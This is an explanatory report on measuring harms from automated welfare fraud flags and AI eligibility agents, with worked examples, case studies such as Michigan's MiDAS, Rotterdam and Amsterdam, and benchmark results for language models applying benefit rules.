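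Suppose software compares the cleaner's claim with her employer's wage report and flags a difference. The agency may suspend her payments while it investigates, so she goes without money even if it eventually clears her. It may demand bank statements and a letter from her employer within ten days, and close her claim if she can't get them in time. It may conclude that it overpaid her last year and deduct the supposed debt from her benefits. Or she may withdraw the claim because the word "fraud" frightens her. The agency could then mistake her for a dishonest claimant who gave up when challenged, and count her withdrawal as a success for the software.

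### How many flagged people are honest

Suppose 2% of the invented agency's 100,000 claimants are committing fraud. A new model catches 80% of them and flags 5% of honest people:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committing fraud** | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| **Honest** | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| **All** | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

About 75% of the people the model flags are honest, even though it flags only 5% of honest people. This is because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. If 20% of 100,000 claimants were committing fraud, the same model would flag 16,000 of them and 4,000 honest people, so only 20% of its flags would be wrong. On test data in which half the cases were fraudulent, about 6% would be wrong. A supplier could truthfully quote that 6% to an agency where about 75% of flags will be wrong.

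If the model flags entitled applicants at the same rate as other honest people, it flags 3,500 of the 70,000. Suppose the agency suspends payment on every flagged claim. After six weeks, 3,000 of these people have cleared their names after a wait, while the other 500 have lost their benefit because they missed a deadline or gave up. If the agency had instead kept paying and first checked each flag against records it already held, the model's error rates would have been the same, but most of the 3,500 might never have noticed they were flagged.

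### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013. It cross-checked claims against other records and spread people's income evenly over time, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an appeals court ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations. Employers reported wages by quarter, and a quarterly total does not show which weeks someone worked. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. His employer reports $6,500, which averages $500 a week over the quarter, so he appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in every week he claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way.

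MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply, according to the appeals court's later opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw). A man who had found work and moved house could therefore be found to have committed fraud without ever seeing the questionnaire. He had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. Michigan's penalties were four times the supposed overpayment, the highest in the country according to Government Technology, so a supposed overpayment of $2,000 could bring a penalty of $8,000.

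The loss could come long after the flag. None of the four claimants left in the lawsuit by 2023 had lost a benefit they were receiving when they were flagged. Months or years later, the state refused them new benefits, seized their tax refunds or took money from their wages. An agency that checked only whether flagged people were still receiving their current benefit would have counted all four as unharmed.

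The agency's director stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), a lawyer who headed the policy group testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and nobody had listened. That November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the automatic decisions violated federal rules.

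The well-known 93% error rate comes from the first part of the state's review. Associated Press (2017) reports that reviewers had examined 22,427 cases decided by the computer alone, out of about 53,600 fraud cases in total. They overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462. The final results, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are lower:

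| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first part of the review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, complete review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The state reversed about 70% of the 62,784 findings in the complete review. Nobody had appealed these findings, and appeals had settled another 4,955 cases. The review as a whole concerned 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case. Ho and colleagues apply the 93% reversal rate too broadly, to nearly 40,000 accused applicants. If the 40,195 cases include all of the first 22,427, the state reversed about 74% of the rest.

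The state reversed 44% of the findings in these cases, even though investigators had handled them the first time. This weakens the argument of states that now defend their fraud software by pointing out that caseworkers make the decisions. The investigators may have seen the computer's flag first and looked for reasons to agree with it.

Some people still owed money after their fraud determinations were reversed. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. In others, the wages in question came from weeks for which the person had not claimed benefits. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of reversals among the staff-assisted cases reviewed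 by then to averaged quarterly wages. Both explanations can be true only if many people had both a wage-averaging error and a real overpayment. An agency reviewing its own flags should record separately whether it overpaid the person, by how much, and whether the person meant to deceive it.

By August 2017 Michigan was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

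### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

In the Dutch scandal, which came to light in 2019, the tax authority used a machine-learning model as one way to choose which parents to investigate. Accounts of the scandal often blame an algorithm for ruining thousands of families, but how much the model contributed remains unclear, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for taking into account whether a parent was a Dutch national.

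The debts were large because of a separate rule about recovery. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, a mother who received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €12,000, but could document only €1,500 of her €2,000 share, would have had to repay the full €10,000 because of the undocumented €500. The country's highest administrative court abandoned this reading of the law in October 2019.

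A fairer model would have spread the investigations differently, but any parent with a missing receipt would still have faced the full debt. Even a model that flagged only parents with real errors in their paperwork would have led to ruinous demands, so testing the flag alone would have missed much of the harm. Changing only the recovery rule would have left the authority singling out foreign parents for suspicion.

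### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank them by their risk of any breach of the rules, deliberate or not. On average it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Investigators sometimes visited homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes, and people could have their benefits cut or ended over small errors.

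Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file. It also obtained the training data, because the city had accidentally left real records in the code of a web page. To test for the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to score in the top tenth. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to do so as people with good Dutch. In the unaltered data, people in financial trouble scored that high more than twice as often as everyone else. When the reporters combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

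These comparisons can't show whom the model flagged wrongly, because the reporters did not have the results of the investigations. If mothers in financial trouble did break the reporting rules more often, that would explain some of the difference. The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. It included only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880, even though age was the most important factor in the score.

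The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that found a breach, about 315 of every 1,000 flagged people had broken a rule, compared with 210 of every 1,000 chosen at random. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model's overall performance "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the model found 105 more breaches per 1,000 investigations, but that is a small gain for a system that concentrated suspicion on struggling mothers and people with poor Dutch.

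Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had found similar bias. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. It later concluded that Dutch-language skills were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. The city defended the purpose of the checks, which was to notice changes in people's lives quickly so that nobody received too much or too little for long. It had written code to check whether the model selected particular groups too often, but confirmed it had never used that code.

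### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications using only 15 pieces of information, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the city's public register of algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided the claim.

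The city allowed Lighthouse Reports to design tests and ran them on its own computers, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The reporters received counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight traits, including gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. The counts covered the training data, a trial without consequences for applicants, and a live pilot. For the original model, they give these results for citizenship:

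| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The measures can conflict because staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data worth investigating, but only 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, no imperfect model can make all the measures equal across them. A better model can still reduce several biases at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing one bias always increases another. The city also admitted that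 the staff judgements behind the 60% and 47% were subjective.

Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. An honest non-Dutch applicant might care more about the third measure, her own chance of being flagged. That chance was 1.7 times as high as an honest Dutch applicant's.

To correct the bias, the city retrained the model, giving less weight to past non-Western applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating and more to those staff had cleared. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In the trial data, this nearly closed the gap between the two groups but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

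The live pilot ran in mid-2023, from April to July according to the city's register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The pilot was short and may have included too few people to rule out chance as part of the explanation. The city had also hoped for fewer, more productive investigations, but it mostly got more of them, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than those under the old process. A higher threshold might have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversed bias would have been harder to fix.

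In late November 2023 Amsterdam announced that it was shelving Smart Check. Its officials had found that the system was still not "fair and effective", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The register marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists among its advantages that it judges cases better than staff and treats groups more equally. Both statements predate the pilot, which is a good reason to test a model on live claims before advertising it.

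### What outsiders can check

Few agencies have let outsiders look this closely. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. The Dutch government kept the risk model behind an earlier system, SyRI, secret even from parliament because it said fraudsters might learn to evade it. One published example of a risk indicator was owning several garages and having owned several vehicles, which was treated as a sign of hidden wealth. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that a court struck down the SyRI legislation in 2020 for breaching the right to privacy. The ruling did not establish how many honest people SyRI had flagged.

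In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions analysed its model for flagging possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Documents released in 2024 showed that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person makes the final decision. But people who ask for an advance usually need the money at once, and may go without food while someone checks the claim.

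Agencies can release useful figures without releasing personal files. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated outside audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage, and found that common ways of anonymising individual records can make comparisons between groups unreliable. Exact counts like Amsterdam's may therefore be more useful than heavily altered records for the simple question of who was wrongly flagged. But the auditor has to trust the agency's arithmetic, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

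### Learning from past investigations

Both Dutch cities trained their models on data about people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. This is the selective labels problem again, because nobody knows what investigators would have found among everyone else.

Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women on a benefit have broken a reporting rule. The agency investigates men at random and finds a breach in 20% of cases. It investigates women only after tip-offs, which are right half the time. A model trained on these cases would rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, although both groups break the rule at the same rate. The agency would then investigate women more. Rotterdam's data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so it could have been distorted in a similar way.

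Retraining sometimes corrects the mistake. If investigators visit thousands of women the model flagged and find breaches in only 20% of cases, a model retrained on those results will lower its estimate of women's risk. But the agency may keep choosing women to investigate based on tip-offs, or investigators may search women's homes more thoroughly because the model has marked them as risky. They would then find small errors in women's claims that they would have missed in men's, and these errors would keep the next model's estimate high. The agency would also investigate fewer men, so the model would get little new evidence about them.

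The labels can also reflect staff prejudice directly. Amsterdam's model learned to predict which applications staff had considered worth investigating. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect applicants with foreign passports, a model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have reproduced that prejudice.

### Using a random comparison group

An agency can avoid this circularity by investigating some claimants chosen at random, whether or not the model flagged them. Suppose the invented agency investigates 1,000 of the 6,500 flagged people and, separately, 1,000 people drawn at random from all 100,000 claimants. The same investigators examine both groups equally thoroughly, without knowing which group each person belongs to.

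They would find about 246 cases of fraud in the flagged group and 20 in the random group, so investigating a flagged person is roughly twelve times as likely to find fraud as investigating someone chosen at random. The other 754 flagged people are honest, which implies that about 4,900 of the 6,500 flags are wrong. The agency can then check how many of the roughly 980 honest people in the random group the model had flagged. It would find about 49, or 5%, which is an honest person's chance of being flagged. About 4 of the random group's 20 fraud cases would have had no flag, which gives a rough idea of how much fraud the model misses.

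The agency should also compare the model with its caseworkers. A third group of 1,000 cases, chosen by caseworkers in the usual way, would show whether the model finds more fraud than they do or flags fewer honest people. Amsterdam couldn't make this comparison during its pilot because the model completely replaced the manual process. Randomly assigning half the applications to each process would have made it possible.

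Random investigations burden the 1,000 people selected, nearly all of whom are honest and none of whom has given any cause for suspicion. The agency should begin with records it already holds, keep paying people during the check and avoid home visits unless it finds something specific. It also needs to check the flagged group the same way, or the comparison will partly measure how hard investigators looked.

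These comparisons still don't show how many entitled people a suspension drives away. To measure that, the agency could take flagged claims where a mistaken payment would be small, suspend half of them at random and keep paying the rest during the investigation. Suppose that three months later 97% of the entitled people in the paid group still have their benefit, compared with 90% in the suspended group. The suspension would have excluded 7% of the entitled people it affected. At that rate, suspending all 3,500 entitled people with flags would exclude 245 of them.

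### When flags are worth using

GAO estimates, in a figure cited by Ho and colleagues, that American unemployment insurance lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud during the pandemic. Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* reports that Michigan alone paid up to $8.5 billion on such claims. The state's screening software was off for part of the pandemic, and the agency confirmed, in reply to a records request from MuckRock, that its filters had been turned off and later reactivated. The shutdown doesn't explain the whole loss, but Michigan, which had earlier falsely accused thousands of people, was now criticised for checking too little.

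Flags can also spare honest people from investigation. To find 1,600 cases of fraud by random checks, the invented agency would have to investigate 80,000 claimants, including 78,400 honest ones. The model finds the same number of cases while investigating only 4,900 honest people. Demanding extra documents from everyone would be even worse than random checks, since some entitled people would fail to produce them. But this argument only holds if the model is much better than chance. If Rotterdam's figures mean what they seem to, the city would have needed about 1,500 random investigations to find what its model found in 1,000. By paying for 500 more checks, it could have dropped the model and spread the burden across all its recipients.

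The case for pausing payment is strongest before a first payment to somebody who may be using a stolen identity, because the agency is unlikely to get that money back. It is much weaker when a known claimant may have misreported a few hours of work, since the agency can keep paying her and recover a small overpayment later. Either way, somebody has to investigate before the agency makes a finding, and if a claimant doesn't answer a letter, the agency should call or visit rather than treat the silence as an admission of guilt.

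A claimant accused of fraud also needs to see the evidence, such as the employer, the weeks and the amount in question. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) surveyed 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in several fields. In the finished cases, people who obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that people with stronger cases may have been more likely to obtain evidence, and the group without evidence is small.

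Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, doubts that technical corrections can rule out discrimination and suggests putting more effort into preventing fraud. For an unemployment agency, that could mean collecting wage data weekly instead of quarterly. The agency would still catch people who really were working while claiming benefits, but it would never send a questionnaire to the man who lost his job after five weeks.

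## Testing how the agent applies eligibility rules

An agent can identify the cleaner correctly, find nothing suspicious in her claim and still wrongly refuse her when it applies the eligibility rules. The agency may have encoded a rule wrongly, for example by giving her family of three the income limit for a family of two. The data may be wrong or out of date, for example if her wage record is from before she lost half her hours. Or the agent may have the right rule and data but reason badly, perhaps by overlooking an exemption.

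These errors need different repairs, so it helps to know how common each one is. In the denial audit, 40 of the 400 refusals for excess income were wrong. The invented agency could correct the facts in those 40 claims and run them through the agent again. Suppose the agent now approves 18, which suggests that bad data caused those refusals. A policy specialist then decides the other 22 by hand from the corrected facts, following each rule exactly as the agency gave it to the agent. If she also refuses a claim, the rule is wrong. If she approves it, the agent has misapplied a correct rule. Suppose she refuses 12 and approves 10. Each audited refusal represents 25 refusals, so bad data would account for about 450 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals for excess income, faulty rules for 300 and faulty reasoning for 250.

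Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the agency should also rerun the 40 claims with their original facts. If the agent approves some of them, bad data may not have been the problem in those cases. A claim can also have two faults. Correcting the cleaner's wage record won't help her if the wrong income limit still excludes her.

### Faulty rules and faulty data

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people on Medicaid would receive. It cut the hours of thousands of residents, according to Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state. He told Axios that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software also mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong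 number of hours, mostly too few. The state could have found much of this before launch by running the algorithm on its existing recipients, listing everyone whose hours would fall, and asking nurses to reassess a random sample of them.

Bad data was a large part of the problem in Tennessee. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the state's Medicaid agency had unlawfully ended people's coverage. Its eligibility system had failed to load some people's information and had assigned others to the wrong household. A correctly coded income limit can still give the wrong answer if the system counts the wrong people's income.

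South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had both kinds of fault. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with little or no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations passed in 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the result of an automated check as final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. One test counted any deposit as income, even if it was a loan or someone else's money. If a woman's sister sends her R1,000 to pay a nephew's school fees, the bank record is accurate, but the rule wrongly counts the money as her income. The opinion piece *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argues that automated checks without human review misread informal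 livelihoods in particular.

The two organisations that challenged the regulations also argued that the databases were unreliable, wrongly excluding people at a rate of 33%, and that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures in a lawsuit, and the 33% is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. But if a third of refusals were wrong, a working appeal system would normally overturn far more than 1% of those appealed. Reviewers who consult the same faulty database are likely to repeat its mistakes.

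The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. Wits University attributes the fall to the new application process. But the grant was mainly digital from the beginning, so the move to online-only applications is unlikely to explain all of it.

In January 2025 the High Court struck down several of the regulations, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person and raise the income threshold. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November, as Damons reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). About 8 million people now receive the grant.

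The South African case also shows a limit of testing software against an agency's own regulations. A refusal over a borrowed R1,000 might follow the regulations exactly, so the test would count it as correct. Lawyers need to check the regulations against the statute and the constitution before anyone uses them to mark an agent's answers.

### Exceptions to exceptions

A language model can misapply a sound rule even when the data is accurate, especially when one exception cancels another. Suppose the invented agency has this rule: "A claimant must work 80 hours a month, unless she cares for a child under six, unless another adult at home can provide the care. A claimant with a medical certificate is always exempt." The second "unless" cancels the childcare exemption when another adult can provide the care, but a medical certificate exempts the claimant either way.

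Let A mean that she works 80 hours, B that she cares for a young child, C that another adult could do so, and D that she has a certificate. Then:

She satisfies the rule if: A or (B and not C) or D

Suppose the cleaner works 60 hours a month and her younger child is four:

| Another adult can provide care | Medical certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Satisfies the rule through childcare |
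| Yes | No | Does not satisfy it |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfies it through the certificate |

In the last case, an agent may find that she works too few hours and that her brother's presence cancels the childcare exemption, then refuse her without considering the certificate. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four conditions, 13 satisfy the rule. An agent that ignored certificates would wrongly refuse three of those 13 but never wrongly approve anyone.

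### The July 2026 test

*Confidently Wrong* tested eight language models on rules like this, using 225 invented cases, though not every model was given every part. Of these cases, 99 were about requirements for British citizenship, 68 about a fictional law on spacecraft crews and 58 about construction insurance. None concerned welfare benefits. Each model received the full text of the rules and a neat list of facts, so the test did not cover reading documents or interviewing applicants.

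In March 2026 the strongest models answered all the citizenship cases correctly. They had more trouble with the spacecraft law, which has three levels of exceptions. The 59-year-old veteran whom Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected was a pilot under this law, and her 1,000 flight hours exempted her from needing a licence. Every mistake the researchers observed in March was a false rejection like this one, in which the model turned down an eligible person or a valid claim.

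Opus 4.6 failed seven of the 68 spacecraft cases. The researchers ran each failed case ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. They then tried a corrective prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. This reduced the false rejections from seven to four but added 20 false approvals, so accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The model approved people with 499 flight hours when the law required 500, and others with expired medical certificates. An agency that counted only false rejections would have thought the new prompt was an improvement. But the researchers tested only one such prompt, and with GPT-5.4 it caused just one mistake, so better instructions may still work for other models or rules.

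In April the researchers repeated parts of the test with the same prompt and model names:

| Model and cases | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74, including 16 new cases |

Several failures had disappeared without an announced version change. Chance is unlikely to explain the change in Opus 4.6, which had consistently given the same wrong answers in March, but Sonnet's loss of two cases could easily be random. Within weeks, an agency that had approved or rejected one of these models in March would have been relying on outdated results, which is one reason to keep testing after launch.

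Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, answered all the spacecraft and insurance cases correctly in April. The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance cases, and it got 18 right. GPT-5.4 got 19 right with its default settings, answering immediately, and all 20 when set to reason first, so an agency should test a model with the exact settings it plans to use. Three of the four model configurations approved the same invalid claim, so current models do not always err towards refusal.

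All the authors work for Aethis, which develops a rival product that decides cases using fixed rules. That product scored 225 out of 225, but the researchers used its own rules to define the correct answers, so the score shows only that it follows those rules consistently. Aethis has published its cases, prompts and results, so others can check the language models' scores.

### Agents that must ask the questions

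An agent that interviews the cleaner also has to work out what to ask. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called BeNYfits, based on 82 New York City programmes. A language model played each applicant and answered questions from a written profile of the household. The agent started with the rules of several programmes but no information about the household. It asked one question at a time, decided when it had enough information, and then predicted which programmes the household qualified for.

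The researchers compared an agent that reasoned in words before each step with one that first turned the rules into a short computer program. The second agent ran the program, asked the applicant for the first missing fact, and repeated this until the program produced an answer. They scored both with F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's "eligible" answers that were right, and recall is the share of truly eligible cases that it found. The rest of the eligible cases are exclusion errors. The figures below are for GPT-4o, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

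| Agent | Average F1 | Eligible cases missed, realistic households | Eligible cases missed, varied households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in words | 35.7 | 75% | 54% |
| Writes a program first | 55.6 | 33% | 61% |

Random guessing would score 36.3, so the first agent did no better than chance. The second had a much higher F1 because it made fewer false approvals, but it missed more eligible cases among the varied households, which the researchers had chosen to cover as many different reasons for qualifying or failing as possible. A benefits agency that compared only the F1 scores would not have noticed that the second agent missed more eligible cases. The figures are rough because the researchers ran each of these agents once and the realistic set contained fewer than 40 eligible cases.

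The agents made mistakes that human interviewers also make. They often asked about the applicant but not about the rest of the household, or asked for a child's age without checking that there was a child. Some stopped asking questions before they had the facts they needed. The program-writing agent could not recover when an applicant answered "I don't know", and a mistake in its program carried over into every later conversation. One of the researchers took the agent's role in 39 cases and got 89.7% right.

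GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Opus 4.7's perfect scores in April 2026 suggest that newer models are much better at applying rules to facts already collected, but they do not show whether those models ask about missing facts, such as the grandmother who lives with the family. An agency can rerun BeNYfits on the model it intends to use and add cases for each of the mistakes above.

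Some programmes also have to rank people by need, which gives a model more room for inconsistency. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,584 assessments of people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. The researchers had two small models compare households in pairs, choosing the more vulnerable each time, and built a full ranking from each model's answers. They then repeated the exercise. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so a household could move a long way up or down the queue when the same model was run again.

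Some of this variation may come from the method, since each run compared a different random 40% of the possible pairs. To keep the data confidential, the researchers also used only models small enough to run on their own computers. In a separate experiment with ten published pairs of households, larger models usually chose the same household each time they compared a pair, but they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others.

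The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the official vulnerability scores. This is weaker evidence against the models, because the official scores have critics too and barely predicted which families received intensive help. Unanswered questions also influenced the models' rankings, which is a concern for any agency whose applicants leave parts of a form blank.

### Deciding directly or running fixed rules

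One way to build an agent is to give the model the regulations and the cleaner's file and let it decide. Another is to have a model or a programmer turn the regulations into fixed rules once, have people check them, and let ordinary software apply them to every claim. The software will then treat the same facts the same way every time, even if the model changes.

The second design removes most errors of reasoning but leaves the other two kinds. *Confidently Wrong* acknowledges that its product cannot guarantee that it has found all the relevant law or encoded it correctly. A person or model must also work out a monthly income from a blurred payslip and decide whether the brother "can provide the care". Arkansas's algorithm was ordinary software too, and it made the same mistakes for everyone they affected.

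The product's results on LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks, are a better guide to its value than its perfect score. A language model extracted the facts from each text, and the software applied the rules. The combination got 94.8% of 949 cases right, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7 alone. Its clearest advantage came on three tasks that the company chose because they suited the product. The developers had also seen the test cases for those tasks while tuning it. On six tasks chosen at random, it did slightly better than Opus 4.7, but the difference could have been due to chance.

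The rules are hard to encode well. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes attempts to turn SNAP and Medicaid policies from seven states into code with GPT-4o and other models of that period. The models did better when the policy logic was simple and the instructions were detailed, and needed human help with anything complex. Newer models write much better code, but it can still leave out an exemption that appears only in an appendix.

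One advantage of fixed rules is that people can inspect and test them thoroughly. A reviewer can try all 16 combinations of the work rule's conditions and know that the software will give the same answers next year. An agency can test a language model on the same combinations. *Confidently Wrong* gives a cost of two cents a case for GPT-5.4, so five runs of every combination would cost $1.60. Even for a rule with ten yes-or-no conditions, five runs of every combination would cost only about $100. But a model that passes may still fail when the same facts appear in a different order or inside a long letter.

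Software of this kind can also check decisions that others have made. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used OpenAI's o1 model to turn the rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, into formal logic. A program called a solver then checked whether the reason an agency gave for its decision was consistent with those rules. In one case, a county had cut off a person living alone because an income of $2,678.41 exceeded the limit of $2,082, and the solver accepted the reason. When the researchers changed the decision to an approval but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction. Across 50 cases, each tested in both versions, the solver was right about 98% of the time.

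Reversing the decision creates an obvious contradiction, so the test is weak evidence that the method would catch subtler faults in real letters. The method also checks the stated reason, not the decision. Most of that person's recorded income was $1,950.30 in unemployment pay. If those payments had already stopped, the stated reason would still have matched the law, and the solver would have accepted a wrongful refusal.

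For most benefits, it is probably best to let a model read documents and ask questions, and to use fixed rules for limits, deductions and exemptions. Terms such as "medical frailty" need a person's judgement, because turning them into a checklist may narrow the law without anyone noticing.

### A test set to run before launch

An agency should test the complete agent, including its prompts, databases and fixed rules, on cases whose right answers people have already established. Experts should write down those answers, with reasons, before they see the agent's. The agency should also keep part of the set hidden from the supplier, so that nobody can tune the agent to it. A useful set would include several kinds of case:

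| Kind of case | Example |
|---|---|
| Known cases | Real claims that auditors have reinvestigated, including wrongful refusals |
| Boundary cases | Income one dollar below the limit, exactly on it and one dollar above |
| Paired cases | The same file with a different surname or the documents in a different order |
| Incomplete files | A missing payslip, or an applicant who answers "I don't know" |
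| Several languages | The same facts in English, Spanish and Vietnamese |
| Repeated runs | The same file ten times |

Boundary cases catch mistakes that typical claims do not. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected an insurance claim on a project worth exactly £500 million, the point at which an exception began, but accepted an otherwise identical claim at £800 million. For benefits, the test set needs a case on each side of every income limit, age limit and deadline.

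With paired cases, the agency checks whether the decision changes. Suppose it runs 500 files twice, once with an English surname and once with an Arabic one, and the decisions differ in 15. The agent refuses only the version with the Arabic name in 12 of these, and only the version with the English name in the other three. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. Pairs that differ only in the order of the documents should always get the same decision, and any difference shows that the agent is unstable.

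When a file is incomplete, the agent should usually ask for what is missing. If the file lacks a payslip, for example, the agency should count how often the agent asks for it, how often it guesses and how often it refuses the application. The agency should also check that the agent's question names the payslip.

A fluent speaker needs to check that translated cases keep the same facts. A Spanish-speaking applicant may say that she receives $900 "quincenal", which generally means twice a month, so her monthly income is $1,800. If the agent takes it to mean every two weeks, it will calculate a monthly income of $1,950 and refuse her if the limit is $1,900.

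Running the same case several times can show whether the agent's answer varies. If an agent gets a case right 90% of the time, a single run will probably miss the problem, but ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. Repeated runs cannot expose a mistake that the agent makes every time.

The error rate on a set full of difficult cases will usually be higher than the rate among real applicants. To estimate the real rate, the agency also needs to score a random sample of ordinary claims separately. Amanda Renteria, the head of Code for America, told Axios that states should try a system in small counties before using it everywhere.

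Caseworkers should decide the same random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers, and with the same chance to ask applicants for missing facts. Suppose 200 people in the sample are entitled to the benefit. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 16 of them and the agent wrongly refuses 10, including six whom the caseworkers also refused. Replacing the caseworkers with the agent would help 10 people but deny the benefit to four whom caseworkers would have approved. The agency should find out why the agent refused those four before launching it.

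## Finding the groups and people on whom errors fall

An agent that wrongly refuses fewer people than caseworkers did may still refuse mostly the same kind of person. Suppose the invented agency cuts its exclusion rate from 10% to 3%, or 2,100 of its 70,000 entitled people. The agent could reach that figure while excluding 41% of a group that makes up 5% of the entitled, and 1% of everyone else:

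Overall rate = (5% × 41%) + (95% × 1%) = 3%

The group has 3,500 members and 1,435 of them go without, which is more than two-thirds of all the errors.

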